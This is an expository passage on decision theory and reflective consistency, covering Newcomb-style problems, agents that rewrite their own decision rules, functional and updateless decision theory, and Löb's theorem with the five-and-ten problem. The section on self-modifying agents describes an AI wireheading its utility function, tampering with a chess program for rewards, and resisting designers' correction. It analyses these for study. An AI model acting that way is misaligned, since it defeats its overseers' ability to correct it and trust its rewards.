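White's main concern is that expected value calculations justify too much. He compares two people who predict that they will behave badly. One wants to phone her mother on Mother's Day but knows from experience that she will say something cruel, so she sends an email instead. The other, Pierre, whom Hieronymi also discusses, gives away his friend's secret early to impress a popular crowd. In both cases, the second-best option has a higher expected value than attempting the best one. Yet sending the email seems responsible, while Pierre seems to be making an excuse.

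White explains the difference by saying that Pierre acts on a reason that loyalty had already outweighed. Selfishness does not explain it, since Pierre's betrayal still seems wrong if he reveals the secret to cheer up someone who is unhappy. In the professor's case, White's rule is that a reason for declining rather than accepting and failing counts only if it is not also a reason for declining rather than accepting and succeeding. White calls this an *anti-opportunism constraint* because it prevents people from profiting from their own expected failures.

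If the professor declines so that the book gets a review, he meets the constraint, because accepting and writing one himself would serve the same aim. Suppose instead that 45 of the 50 points for declining come from a holiday he can take only if he declines. The holiday is also a reason to prefer declining to writing the review, and by hypothesis it is not a good enough reason for that preference. Without the holiday, declining is worth 5 points and accepting is worth 10, so he should accept and try to write the review even though he predicts that he won't.

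The constraint can't be stated in terms of the professor's total utilities, because the source of the value can't be recovered from the number 50. White acknowledges that the constraint would have no effect if all reasons came from one value, such as total happiness, though he finds that view implausible. An agent that maximises a single utility function therefore can't tell self-management from opportunism unless its designer, or the agent itself on reflection, separates the reasons behind each number.

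White is less sure about Patty, who is giving up smoking but keeps a nearly full packet of cigarettes because she will probably relapse and would then save $10. She breaks no rule against opportunism, since saving money is compatible with giving up for good. But throwing the packet away would help her quit. Expected value may be enough to explain why keeping it is a mistake, because even a small increase in her chance of quitting is worth more than $10. White is inclined to add that someone committed to quitting should care first about succeeding and only then about the cost of failure.

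### Desire Reflection

The man at the dinner party changes his mind because of the wine. Someone who changes her mind about what to choose because she has *learned* something is in a different position, and here Arntzenius proposes a counterpart of the Reflection principle for desires. Let D₁(X) be how desirable X is to an agent now, and D₂(X) how desirable it will be to her later. *Desire Reflection* requires that

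D₁(X) = E₁[D₂(X)]

where E₁ is her present expectation. The principle permits changes of taste. You can prefer bananas today and know that you will prefer oranges tomorrow. But you can't prefer a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning you will prefer an orange for that same lunch.

A person who violates the principle can be exploited, like the woman who bet on snow. Suppose a stall delivers orange juice to you every morning. You would pay 10 cents today to have coffee instead the day after tomorrow, and you know that tomorrow you will pay 10 cents to change the order back. The stallholder can collect 20 cents and bring you the orange juice you would have had anyway. You can foresee this and refuse, but Arntzenius still finds the foreseeable reversal worrying.

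His argument needs only a weak version of the principle, which forbids reversals that happen merely because the agent conditionalises on new evidence. He imagines a friend who shares your initial beliefs and utilities but has learned more than you, and who can tell you only what to do. You should take the friend's advice, and your better-informed future self is in the same position as the friend.

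Arntzenius argues that evidential decision theory violates even the weak version. In his variant of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box contains $10 or nothing, the other box contains $1, and the predictor is right 90% of the time. Mary types her choice into a computer. Before anyone carries it out, she sees what is in the opaque box, though by then she is not completely sure what she typed. Her evidential values are

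| | Opaque box only | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Before she looks | 9 | 2 |
| After seeing $0 | 0 | 1 |
| After seeing $10 | 10 | 11 |

Mary prefers one box now, but she knows that whatever she sees, she will wish she had taken both. A causal agent prefers both boxes by $1 both before and after looking, so it foresees no reversal. Arntzenius shows that causal decision theory generally satisfies the weak principle, as long as it describes causal situations finely enough that each situation, together with an act, determines the outcome or its chances.

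The blog post *Desire Reflection* disputes the result about evidential theory. It argues that Reflection for desires follows from Reflection for beliefs under the conditions in which the latter is plausible. Suppose you will later value an act at *x*, as a rational response to what you learn. Then you must learn one of the things that you now think would make the act worth *x*. So, on that supposition, the act is already worth *x* to you.

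This proof and Arntzenius's table are compatible because they concern different versions of the principle. The blog post's version is conditional, and Mary satisfies it. If she will later value taking both boxes at 11, she will have seen the $10, and conditional on that, she values taking both boxes at 11 now. Arntzenius's version averages over her possible later values. If Mary thinks she is equally likely to make either choice, she is 50% confident that she will see $10, so she expects to value taking both boxes later at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 11 = 6. Her present value is 2, because she calculates it using the 10% chance of finding $10 *given* that she takes both boxes.

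The averaged version weights what Mary might learn by probabilities that don't depend on her act, and causal and evidential theorists disagree about exactly this step. The friend's advice doesn't settle the disagreement either, since two-boxers already appeal to a friend who has looked in the box. So the violation gives a committed one-boxer little new reason to give up evidential theory. Causal agents who meet the principle can still foresee disagreeing with their later choices, as Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer does when he pays on Monday to prevent his own purchase on Tuesday, although he will learn nothing in between.

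### Spohn's rule for foreseen changes of taste

A sophisticated chooser predicts his later choices but judges them by his present preferences. This makes sense for the man at the dinner party, who will judge badly after the wine, but less sense for someone deciding whether to get an education, which is partly meant to improve one's judgement.

Spohn therefore has the agent rank the points of view it might come to have. A change is *favourable* if it leads to a better point of view, as learning normally does, and *unfavourable* if it leads to a worse one, as forgetting and drunkenness do. Some changes, such as those that come with age, may be neither. The agent still predicts that its later self will act on its later preferences. But it evaluates those acts from the best point of view it could reach by undergoing the favourable changes and avoiding the unfavourable ones.

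Suppose a man now values an evening at the opera at 2 and an evening at the cinema at 5. A course in music would change his values to 9 for the opera and 1 for the cinema, and he would then go to the opera. Whether he should take the course depends on what he thinks of the taste it would give him:

| His view of the trained taste | Value with the course | Value without it |
|---|---|---|
| Better than his present taste | 9 | 1 |
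| Neither better nor worse | 9 | 5 |
| Worse than his present taste | 2 | 5 |

If he thinks the trained taste is better, he uses it to judge both futures. If he thinks it is worse, he judges both by his present taste and avoids the course. Spohn says that Strotz's method in effect covers only the second case. If he thinks neither taste is better, he judges each future by the taste he would have in it. This requires comparing utilities across different tastes, and Arntzenius leaves open whether such comparisons make sense.

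*Reflective choice* (Spohn, 2025) restates the argument that sophisticated choice cannot deal adequately with changing beliefs and preferences in general, and that the agent also needs a second-order assessment of which changes are favourable. Spohn's rule takes that assessment as given. He observes that people tend to distrust changes that others force on them, such as the effects of advertising, and to welcome changes they have chosen, but he offers no general test of which changes are favourable. Two people who expect the same change but assess it differently can therefore both follow his rule correctly and make opposite choices.

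### When the present self is at fault

In an example from Briggs, how an agent should respond to a predicted change in her beliefs depends on what she thinks would cause it. An agnostic is considering studying at William James University, where all the professors think people may choose what to believe. She is 90% confident that if she enrols, she will become a theist, with a credence of 0.9 that God exists. If she thinks the university would corrupt her judgement, she has no reason to become more religious now. If she thinks it would only teach her to notice true evidence that she currently misses, and that she would respond to it correctly, then on the supposition that she will reach 0.9, her credence should already be 0.9. She would be wrong to trust her future judgement completely without letting it affect her present opinion.

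Briggs also allows her to decide that the university is worth attending for other reasons, even though it will damage her judgement. She should then expect to disagree with her later self, because she correctly foresees the damage she has accepted.

For choices, the present self is at fault when it relies on a later step it does not expect to take. The man who drives to the party counting on a cab home makes this mistake if he knows he will drive home, and so does the professor if he accepts for the sake of a review he has a 10% chance of writing. On White's account, the professor would also be at fault if he welcomed his procrastination as a reason to go on holiday. If he declines so that someone else can write the review, his choice today is sound, though it is still wrong that he would have put the review off if he had accepted it.

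## Would the agent keep its own decision rule?

Professor Procrastinate can decline an invitation, but he can't turn himself into someone who finishes reviews. An agent that can rewrite its own code could make that kind of change. Reflective consistency depends on whether it would want to, and we can test this in three steps:

1. The agent lists the decision rules it could run, including its present one.
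2. For each rule, it predicts what would happen if it adopted that rule.
3. It ranks the results by its present standards and adopts the rule that comes out on top.

The agent passes if no other rule ranks above its own. Its current decision theory already affects step 2, because a causal agent considers what adopting a rule would cause, while an evidential agent considers what adopting it would be evidence of.

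### Before and after the prediction

Suppose a causal agent will face Newcomb's problem tomorrow, and the predictor will read its code tonight. This afternoon it can keep its rule or replace it with one that takes one box. Its choice influences what the predictor will find, so the causal values are

- keep the rule: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000
- replace it: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000

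The agent would pay up to $979,000 to get rid of its own decision rule.

If the predictor read the code yesterday and has already filled the boxes, the agent keeps its rule because, by causal standards, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, as in the original problem. The agent keeps its rule even if the predictor could tell from the old code whether it would rewrite itself today. In that case, agents that rewrite themselves would usually find the million, but a causal agent ignores this because rewriting its code can't change what is already in the box.

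By causal standards, the best successor therefore treats these two predictors differently. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, it takes one box if the predictor examined the successor itself, and both if the predictor examined the parent and worked out what kind of successor the parent would write. Any agents that the successor creates will use the same cutoff, the moment when the original agent first wrote new code. Anyone who isn't a causal theorist will find this cutoff arbitrary. Two predictors can be equally accurate and offer the same prizes, yet the successor usually gets a million dollars from one and a thousand from the other.

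Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar test to compare Newcomb's problem with the smoking case, which two-boxers often treat as parallel. They imagine offering a causal agent two binding commitments, one to take only one box and one never to smoke. The agent accepts the first if it takes effect before the prediction. It refuses the second, because giving up smoking would deprive it of a pleasure worth $1,000 without changing its chance of cancer. So even by causal standards, the two cases differ in what an agent should commit to.

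Evidential agents would keep their decision rule in Newcomb's problem but not in Parfit's desert. An agent that will refuse to pay the driver has a 1% chance of rescue, which gives it an expected value of $10,000. If it could rewrite itself before meeting the driver so that it would pay, its expected value would be 0.99 × (1,000,000 − 1,000) = $989,010.

A satisficer also passes the test, but it accepts other designs too, so we can't infer from its passing what it will become. Suppose it rewrites itself repeatedly, choosing at random among acceptable designs, and one in ten of these is a maximiser. The chance that it hasn't become a maximiser after 20 rewrites is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Once it does, it will ordinarily stay a maximiser, since a maximiser expects less utility from going back to satisficing.

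### Rules designed to pass

An agent would have no reason to rewrite itself if it already did whatever it would have committed to. This is the idea behind *updateless decision theory*. An updateless agent looks for the policy with the highest expected utility according to the credences it had before it observed anything. It then does what that policy prescribes in its current situation, even if its observations make another act look better.

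*Functional decision theory*, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, starts from the idea that an agent's decision is the output of a mathematical function. The agent asks which output of that function would lead to the best results. In one of their examples, the agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
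| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A causal agent defects because defecting pays $1,000 more whatever her twin does, so she and her twin get $1,000 each. A functional agent notices that her twin is going through the same reasoning, so they will make the same choice. She compares the $1,000,000 she gets if both cooperate with the $1,000 she gets if both defect, and cooperates.

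Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between the twins *subjunctive dependence*. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, though neither influences the other. In the same way, Newcomb's predictor has a model of the agent's decision function, so the agent doesn't treat the prediction as fixed when she imagines a different decision. The gene or lesion in the smoking case contains no such model, so she does treat her chance of cancer as fixed, and she smokes. In the notation of MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the value of an option is

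F(A) = Σ P(S † A) × U(A & S)

where P(S † A) is the probability that S would have if the agent's algorithm produced A in this situation. The formula gives one-boxing a value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so a functional agent has no need to replace itself before the prediction.

### A causal route to one box

Yudkowsky and Soares give up causal decision theory to take one box. Spohn argues in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* that one-boxing doesn't require giving it up. He had been a committed two-boxer since 1976, but he came to think that complaining that irrationality is rewarded was a sign of poor rationality.

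Spohn develops his argument alongside Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks your intention, and if you pass, you get the money whether or not you drink. By noon you will have no reason to drink, and if you expect this, it is hard to see how you can form the intention.

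According to Spohn, the usual model of this problem leaves out the decision. It contains the act of drinking and the scanner's reading, but not the state of mind that leads to the act. He adds the decision as a separate variable. If you decide before midnight, your decision causes both of the others:

reading ← decision → drinking

Deciding to drink therefore gets you $10,000 and a few hours of illness, which is better than getting neither. This is ordinary causal reasoning applied to the decision rather than to the act. This reasoning works only if the decision is firm, so Spohn counts you as decided only if you intend not to reconsider at noon.

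Spohn draws the same diagram for Newcomb's problem, with the decision causing both the prediction and the choice of boxes. Deciding to take one box is then better by causal standards. The philosopher Ellery Eells had instead supposed that some unknown earlier factor causes both the prediction and the decision. On Eells's diagram, the tickle defence applies and the agent should take both boxes. Spohn accepts that conclusion but thinks his own diagram fits the problem better.

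The choice between the diagrams depends on when the agent decides. In the usual story, people hear about the boxes only after the predictor has filled them, so a decision they make then comes too late to influence the prediction. Spohn answers that they may have been committed to one-boxing all along and discover this when they deliberate. He compares this to beliefs we hold without having considered them, such as the belief that no polar bears live in Africa. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account, and it is hard to count a disposition someone never considered as a decision. The argument is stronger for the toxin puzzle, because there the offer comes before midnight and you have time to make up your mind.

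### Bombs, blackmail and impossible suppositions

Functional agents act as if bound by commitments they never made, and critics find some of the results absurd. In MacAskill's best-known case, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in the left box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take the right one. The predictor erred only once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying that she had predicted "right". The agent is the last person in the universe, so her choice won't affect anyone else.

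According to MacAskill, a functional agent takes the left box and burns. He thinks this choice violates a principle that any decision theory should respect, which he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*: if an agent is certain what each option will lead to, she should choose the one with the best outcome.

Abram Demski, who defends updateless decision theory, replied to MacAskill that we should judge the choice by the probabilities that define the problem, before the agent sees the bomb. A policy of taking the left box gives her a one in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death, and a policy of taking the right box almost always costs her $100. By that standard, the left box is better unless burning is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. This explains why someone might want to commit in advance to taking the left box, but not why she should take it once she has seen the bomb, unless one already accepts that she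 should act on her earlier probabilities.

The example also depends on whether the predictor simulated the agent seeing a bomb in the left box, which MacAskill leaves open, as a reader pointed out. If the simulated agent saw no bomb there, an agent who does see one can take the right box without changing what the simulation did. The objection therefore works only if the predictor simulated what the agent would do on seeing a bomb.

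Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, makes a similar objection with lower stakes. Someone can avoid public ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and she knows she will never face such a threat again. Functional decision theory advises her to refuse, because blackmailers rarely threaten people who won't pay. Schwarz calls this advice "insane", since she is already being blackmailed and can't change that. One critic suggested that an agent in this position may be only a hypothetical version of herself in the blackmailer's reasoning. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

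His example about procreation raises a separate difficulty. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist and be miserable than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended having no children, he would probably never have been born, so the theory tells him to have them. An agent in his place who follows causal decision theory has no children and a better life. This case is awkward for anyone who defends functional decision theory by the benefits of having a good disposition, because the man's own disposition had no effect on whether he was born.

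The theory also requires an agent to suppose something impossible. If her decision function in fact outputs "one box", supposing that it outputs "two boxes" is like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so the supposition would imply both that the opaque box is full and that it is empty. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that no one yet knows how to reason from such suppositions. Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes both boxes, which is at least possible.

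MacAskill adds that there may be no fact about whether two physical systems run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators do the same sums only if the minus sign means "positive" in that country. A predictor also may not run anything like the agent's algorithm. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, a predictor could do better than chance by asking where people come from. A functional agent would apparently treat that as a mere correlation and take both boxes. Demski suggested that defenders could accept this result, but MacAskill thinks it removes much of the reason for adopting the theory, because the intuition in favour of one-boxing doesn't depend on how the predictor works.

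These problems are more serious than the disagreements about bombs and blackmail, because they leave the theory's recommendations unclear in many cases. Updateless decision theory avoids some of them. Demski says it is well defined for single-player problems with a known structure, where the agent can compare whole policies without supposing anything impossible. He regards functional decision theory as an umbrella term for theories of this kind.

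### Whether self-approval is a mark of rationality

An agent can approve of its own rule even when that rule is plainly bad. Yudkowsky and Soares mention the rule of always picking the option that comes first alphabetically. An agent that follows this rule and is offered the options "keep" and "replace" will keep the rule, because K comes before R.

Failing the test doesn't prove that a rule is bad either. Schwarz imagines someone who gives good options to causal agents and bad ones to functional agents. A functional agent that expected this would turn itself into a causal agent. Yudkowsky and Soares call such problems unfair, because they reward or punish an agent for how it decides. They say Newcomb's predictor responds only to which boxes the agent will take, so a causal agent that fails there is responsible for its own failure. MacAskill objects that they can't define the class of fair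 problems precisely. Causal theorists also deny that Newcomb's problem is fair, because the result depends on the opaque box's contents, which the agent doesn't control.

A deeper disagreement is about what a decision theory should evaluate. MacAskill distinguishes the rules for winning at chess from advice on how to play. A player wins by checkmate, but one who thinks only about checkmate will play worse than one who also remembers not to bring her queen out too early. Similarly, causal decision theory could be the correct standard for acts even if an agent that decided by it would do worse than others. MacAskill therefore proposes applying causal decision theory separately to acts, characters and rules. It may then be right for someone to become a person who cooperates with her twin, and also right for her to defect when she has to choose.

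*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) uses this division to make functional decision theory easier to accept. It proposes that an agent commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier, while admitting that some of the resulting acts will be irrational. The proposal has the same limit as a causal agent's successor, since a commitment can't influence predictions made before it. The essay argues that this hardly matters for people, because nobody has yet predicted them in enough detail.

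In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou discusses arguments that the benefits of a way of deliberating can make it rational to act on it, even against one's preferences at the time. These arguments need a reason why the merits of a procedure should carry over to each act it produces. Without one, a causal agent that wants to replace its decision rule can accept that having the rule makes it worse off and still think that two-boxing is rational.

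The test is still useful to someone designing an agent, whatever it shows about rationality, because an agent that can rewrite itself and would prefer another rule may not keep the one its designer chose. Schwarz points out that the designer could change the agent's goals instead of its rule. In his version of the twins' dilemma, each prisoner gets five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. A selfish causal agent confesses. A causal agent who cares equally about her twin's sentence counts two years in total if both stay silent and ten in every other case, so silence is never worse for her than confessing and is sometimes better. Changing her goals in this way wouldn't make her take one box in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks real agents practically never face that problem.

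### When the agent can change what it wants

So far the agent has kept its goals and considered changing how it pursues them, but it might also be able to change the goals. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an intelligent system will try to keep its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still pursues them. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves that whether an agent does this depends on how it values the future.

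In their model, an agent chooses two things at each step: an act in the world, and the utility function or policy it will have at the next step. They distinguish three ways of calculating the value of such a choice:

- A *hedonistic* agent judges each future situation by the utility function it will have at that time.
- An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present utility function but assumes that it will go on acting on its present policy, whatever it does to itself.
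- A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts its future acts from the policy it will actually have.

Their example is a program that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards between 0 and 1. It discovers a bug that lets it change its utility function to one that always returns 1. To add some numbers, suppose that it earns an average of 0.5 per step if it plays properly and 0.1 if it no longer cares about winning. Suppose also that it multiplies the value of each later step by a further 0.9, so that a constant reward of 1 is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The three agents then calculate as follows:

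| Agent | Leave the utility function alone | Change it to "always 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change because it will then rate every situation as perfect. Everitt and colleagues prove that this policy is always optimal by hedonistic standards. They warn that such an agent might afterwards care only about surviving to enjoy its high ratings, though it might instead not care whether anyone switches it off. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the change, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent foresees that the change would make it stop trying to win, so it leaves its utility function alone.

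The proof for realistic agents is short. Suppose a realistic agent chose a successor that acts worse, by the agent's present utility function, in some situation it might reach. The agent could have done better by keeping its own policy, so choosing that successor was not optimal. An optimal realistic agent therefore adopts only policies that act optimally, by its original utility function, in every situation that actually arises. An earlier result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) relied on the assumption that an agent changes itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues drop this assumption and show that even an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily makes only harmless changes.

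This result requires more than an accurate self-model. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent could know that its acts will change its future policy and still calculate values in the ignorant way. Its choices would then conflict with its predictions about itself.

The theorem also assumes that the agent's beliefs about how the environment will respond don't depend on which policies or utility functions it has installed. This excludes Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor could read the agent's code and fill the boxes accordingly. This is why a realistic agent can keep its policy, while a causal agent that expects such a predictor would pay to replace its own. The theorem further assumes that the agent knows the effects of each modification, which is demanding if it has to trust a successor's proofs.

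The result also doesn't make a realistic agent safe. The chess program would leave its utility function alone, but it might still tamper with the chessboard program to receive rewards for games it hadn't won. If its designers gave it the wrong utility function, it would resist their attempts to correct it. It might also stop itself from exploring if that lowered its expected utility, even though it needs to explore to find mistakes in its world model.

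### Which mistakes reflection can correct

A paperclip maximiser that calculates realistically has a good reason to correct its false beliefs about steel, because they lead it to make fewer paperclips, but it has no such reason to stop wanting paperclips. Yudkowsky generalises this contrast in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*. He uses the title's term for a feature of an agent that could take several values, where an agent with any one of them would normally choose to keep it. His example is a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he doesn't want anyone to die and can foresee that he would kill people after taking it.

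Yudkowsky expects a self-improving system to overcome failures such as misunderstanding general relativity or losing at poker, without anyone having to fix each one. He doesn't expect it to correct its goals in the same way. He thinks it may not correct its decision theory either, since updateless agents and the successors of causal agents both seem to approve of themselves. It may also fail to correct its *prior*, the credences it starts with before it has any evidence, because an agent normally wants its copies to share its prior or to have updated it on evidence. If the prior leaves the agent open to *Pascal's mugging*, in which someone controls its behaviour with wildly improbable promises of enormous rewards, learning more about the world might not fix the problem.

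The discussion under Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* proposes an alternative, a system that defers to human judgement about priors and decision theories and would replace its temporary settings with ones people endorsed on reflection. The reply was that such a system needs a model of human judgement, and the same mistakes could reappear in that model. If its designers had never heard of Pascal's mugging, the system might learn a simple rule that fits everything they approved in training but fails when someone tries the mugging. Deference would give the system a reason to accept correction, which the paperclip maximiser lacks, but only if the system has learned what people would endorse on reflection.

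All this assumes that reason can't criticise an agent's ultimate goals. Many decision theorists leave the question aside. Spohn, in *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, says that evaluating beliefs and desires is traditionally not a task for decision theory, though he considers it urgent. A critic who thinks reason constrains goals would say that the self-replacement test can't show that the paperclip maximiser is rational, because the machine uses its desire for paperclips to judge that same desire. The student's conviction that examiners toss coins would also pass if she used it to judge whether it was reasonable. According to the critic, a fully rational agent would also ask whether anything makes paperclips worth wanting, and would stop wanting them if it found nothing.

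Yudkowsky's claim is about what a machine will do, so it could be true even if the critic is right about rationality. Calling the paperclip maximiser irrational won't change its behaviour unless it responds to the kind of reasons the critic has in mind. To show that reflection will correct its goal, she would have to argue that no machine could become very good at predicting and planning without also coming to respond to such reasons.

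## Agents that prove theorems about their own choices

A program that can rewrite its own code can also read it, so if the code is deterministic, the program could in principle prove what it is about to do. Several researchers have studied agents that choose by proving theorems about their own choices. The agent's world model is a set of axioms, its predictions are theorems, and it takes the option with the best payoff it can prove. Such an agent can take $5 when it could have had $10, even though every statement it relied on is true.

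### Löb's theorem

The mistake depends on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Since numbers can encode programs and proofs, PA can express statements about what a program will do and about what PA itself can prove. Let □P be the arithmetical statement that PA proves P, and let PA ⊢ P be our own claim, made from outside, that a proof of P exists. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, states the theorem as follows:

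if PA ⊢ (□P → P), then PA ⊢ P

In words, if PA can prove that P would be true if it were provable, then PA can prove P.

PA can prove □P → P only when it can prove P itself. This is surprising, because anyone who trusts PA believes □P → P for every P. For example, if PA proved □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, it would prove its own consistency, because it also proves 0 ≠ 1, and by Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1 as well. So PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

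The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "if L is provable, then P".

1. Suppose L is provable. Then PA proves what L says, which is □L → P.
2. PA can check any proof, so it also proves □L. Putting the two together, it proves P. So □L → □P.
3. By assumption, □P → P. So □L → P.
4. Step 3 is exactly what L says, and PA can carry out all this reasoning itself, so PA has proved L.
5. PA can therefore prove □L, and with step 3 it proves P.

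The theorem goes further than the earlier examples of self-fulfilling predictions. If PA proves that some statement would be true if PA proved it, then PA proves the statement. The evidence about Laila, by contrast, did not show which self-fulfilling belief to adopt.

Levine describes FairBot, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against programs whose code it can read, and cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself, even though each program's choice depends on a proof about the other's. Peano arithmetic can prove that if "both cooperate" is provable, both programs will find a proof and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, "both cooperate" is therefore provable, so they do cooperate.

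### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent is a program that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. A second program, the "universe", pays out whatever the agent takes, and the agent knows the code of both programs. In the *Embedded Agency* version, the agent spends a long time searching for a proof that taking the $5 pays more than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

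The agent may find such a proof, even though we would expect it not to. Let S be the statement "if I take 5 I get 5, and if I take 10 I get 0".

1. Suppose S is provable. Then the agent's search succeeds, and it takes the 5.
2. The universe pays 5, so the first half of S is true.
3. The agent does not take the 10, so the second half has a false antecedent. In ordinary logic, a conditional with a false antecedent is true whatever its consequent says.
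4. So S is true. This reasoning uses only the code of the two programs, so PA can carry it out and prove □S → S.
5. By Löb's theorem, S is provable. The agent finds a proof and takes the 5.

The agent searches only for proofs up to some length, so strictly speaking the argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states one that goes back to work by Andrew Critch. Suppose a system can prove, for all large *k*, that some statement about *k* is true if it has a proof of length at most *k*. Then for every *k* above some threshold, the statement has such a proof. So an agent may take the 10 with a short search but takes the 5 with a long enough one. Levine lists as an open problem how much longer the proof given by Löb's theorem can be than the proof it starts from.

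The agent passes every reasonable test of coherence. It takes the option with the better proven payoff, and it can correctly prove that it will take the 5. The student who thinks examiners toss coins could discover her mistake by looking at how they mark, but all of this agent's theorems are true, and it will never see evidence against "if I take 10 I get 0", because it never takes the 10. More thinking doesn't help either, because the agent found the proof by thinking.

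The agent's mistake is to use the conditional to predict what an action would lead to. "If I take 10 I get 0" is true only because the agent won't take the 10, and "if I take 10 I get a million" is true for the same reason. Neither describes what the agent would get by taking the 10. Researchers call such conditionals *spurious counterfactuals*. An agent that derives its predictions about the other options from its prediction of its own choice can therefore choose badly, even when its choice agrees perfectly with an accurate self-model.

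The example may seem rigged, because the agent takes the 10 only by default. An agent that looked for the payoffs of both options and acted on the shortest proofs would take the 10, since the universe's code makes it easy to prove that each bill pays its face value. But if we replace the universe with an equivalent program that is hard to analyse, the proof of face value becomes long while the spurious proof stays short.

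According to *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014), such an agent can go wrong only if it knows the order in which it searches for proofs, because it must be able to infer "I will find that proof before any proof of a different payoff" from "a proof exists". *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that accepts proofs from another program and checks that they are valid. A malicious program can still give it a valid but spurious proof that makes it choose badly.

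Fallenstein (2013) argues in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* that the problem arises because the agent compares options. An agent avoids the problem if it only needs to prove that its action will earn at least $7, because it then relies on a conditional about the action it does take, and the antecedent of that conditional is true. But someone has to choose the threshold, and with a threshold of $4 the agent might take the $5. The problem also returns if the agent has a fallback option and departs from it only for something provably better.

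### The chicken rule

The best-known repair stops the agent from proving what it will do. Before it compares any payoffs, it checks whether PA proves that it will *not* take some option, and if so, it takes that option at once. Vladimir Nesov proposed this rule, which people call "playing chicken with the universe". Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, proved that it works for an agent with an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a statement is provable. Applied to the two bills, the proof goes like this:

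1. From the universe's code alone, PA proves "if I take 10 I get 10".
2. Suppose PA also proved "if I take 10 I get 0". The agent can't get both amounts, so PA would prove that it does not take the 10.
3. The chicken rule would then make the agent take the 10, and PA would have proved something false.
4. So if PA proves only truths, it does not prove the spurious conditional.

The agent resembles Scriven's contrary diner, but it defies only proofs about itself. It never has to defy one, because no sound system can contain such a proof, for the same reason that no announced forecast can be right about the box with the red and green lights. Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem, where the agent takes one box because the code that fills the opaque box runs the agent's program.

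Benson-Tilsen shows that something like this rule is unavoidable for a simple class of agents. His agent also has an oracle. For each option, the agent goes through a list of possible payoffs and records the first one it can prove. If PA proves that the agent won't take the 10, every payoff for the 10 is provable, so the agent records whichever comes first on the list. An agent whose lists begin with "5 pays 5" and "10 pays 0" takes the 5. If both lists begin with the highest possible payoff, a proof that the agent won't take an option would make that option look as good as possible, which has the same effect as the chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen proves that no other ordering guarantees the best choice to an agent that doesn't know in advance which option pays what.

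Benson-Tilsen is not happy with this result, because the agent protects itself by "deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge". The agent can't prove what it will do, although an outsider with stronger axioms can. He also leaves open whether the agent would delete the rule if it could edit its own code, so the rule may fail the self-replacement test.

*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* argues that the rule leaves a gap. Suppose the agent always pictures a number just before choosing it, and never pictures any other. One might prove from a scan of the agent that it will picture only 5, without first proving that it will choose 5. If it takes the 10, it also pictures 10, which contradicts that result, so one can prove that taking the 10 yields any payoff at all. The objection fails against Slepnev's agent, because the same facts imply that it won't take the 10, and the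 oracle would report that this is provable. It is a better objection to an agent with a limited search, which might find such a spurious conditional before it finds a proof about its own choice.

### Exploration and separate counterfactuals

Real agents are never quite certain what they will do, since a cosmic ray could always damage a circuit. This uncertainty makes the conditional probabilities well defined, because the agent no longer divides by zero, but they can still be absurd. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had scrambled its circuits. It expects going right to end badly, because a scrambled agent would do many other foolish things too. If it goes left for this reason, its choice isn't based on any information about the right path itself.

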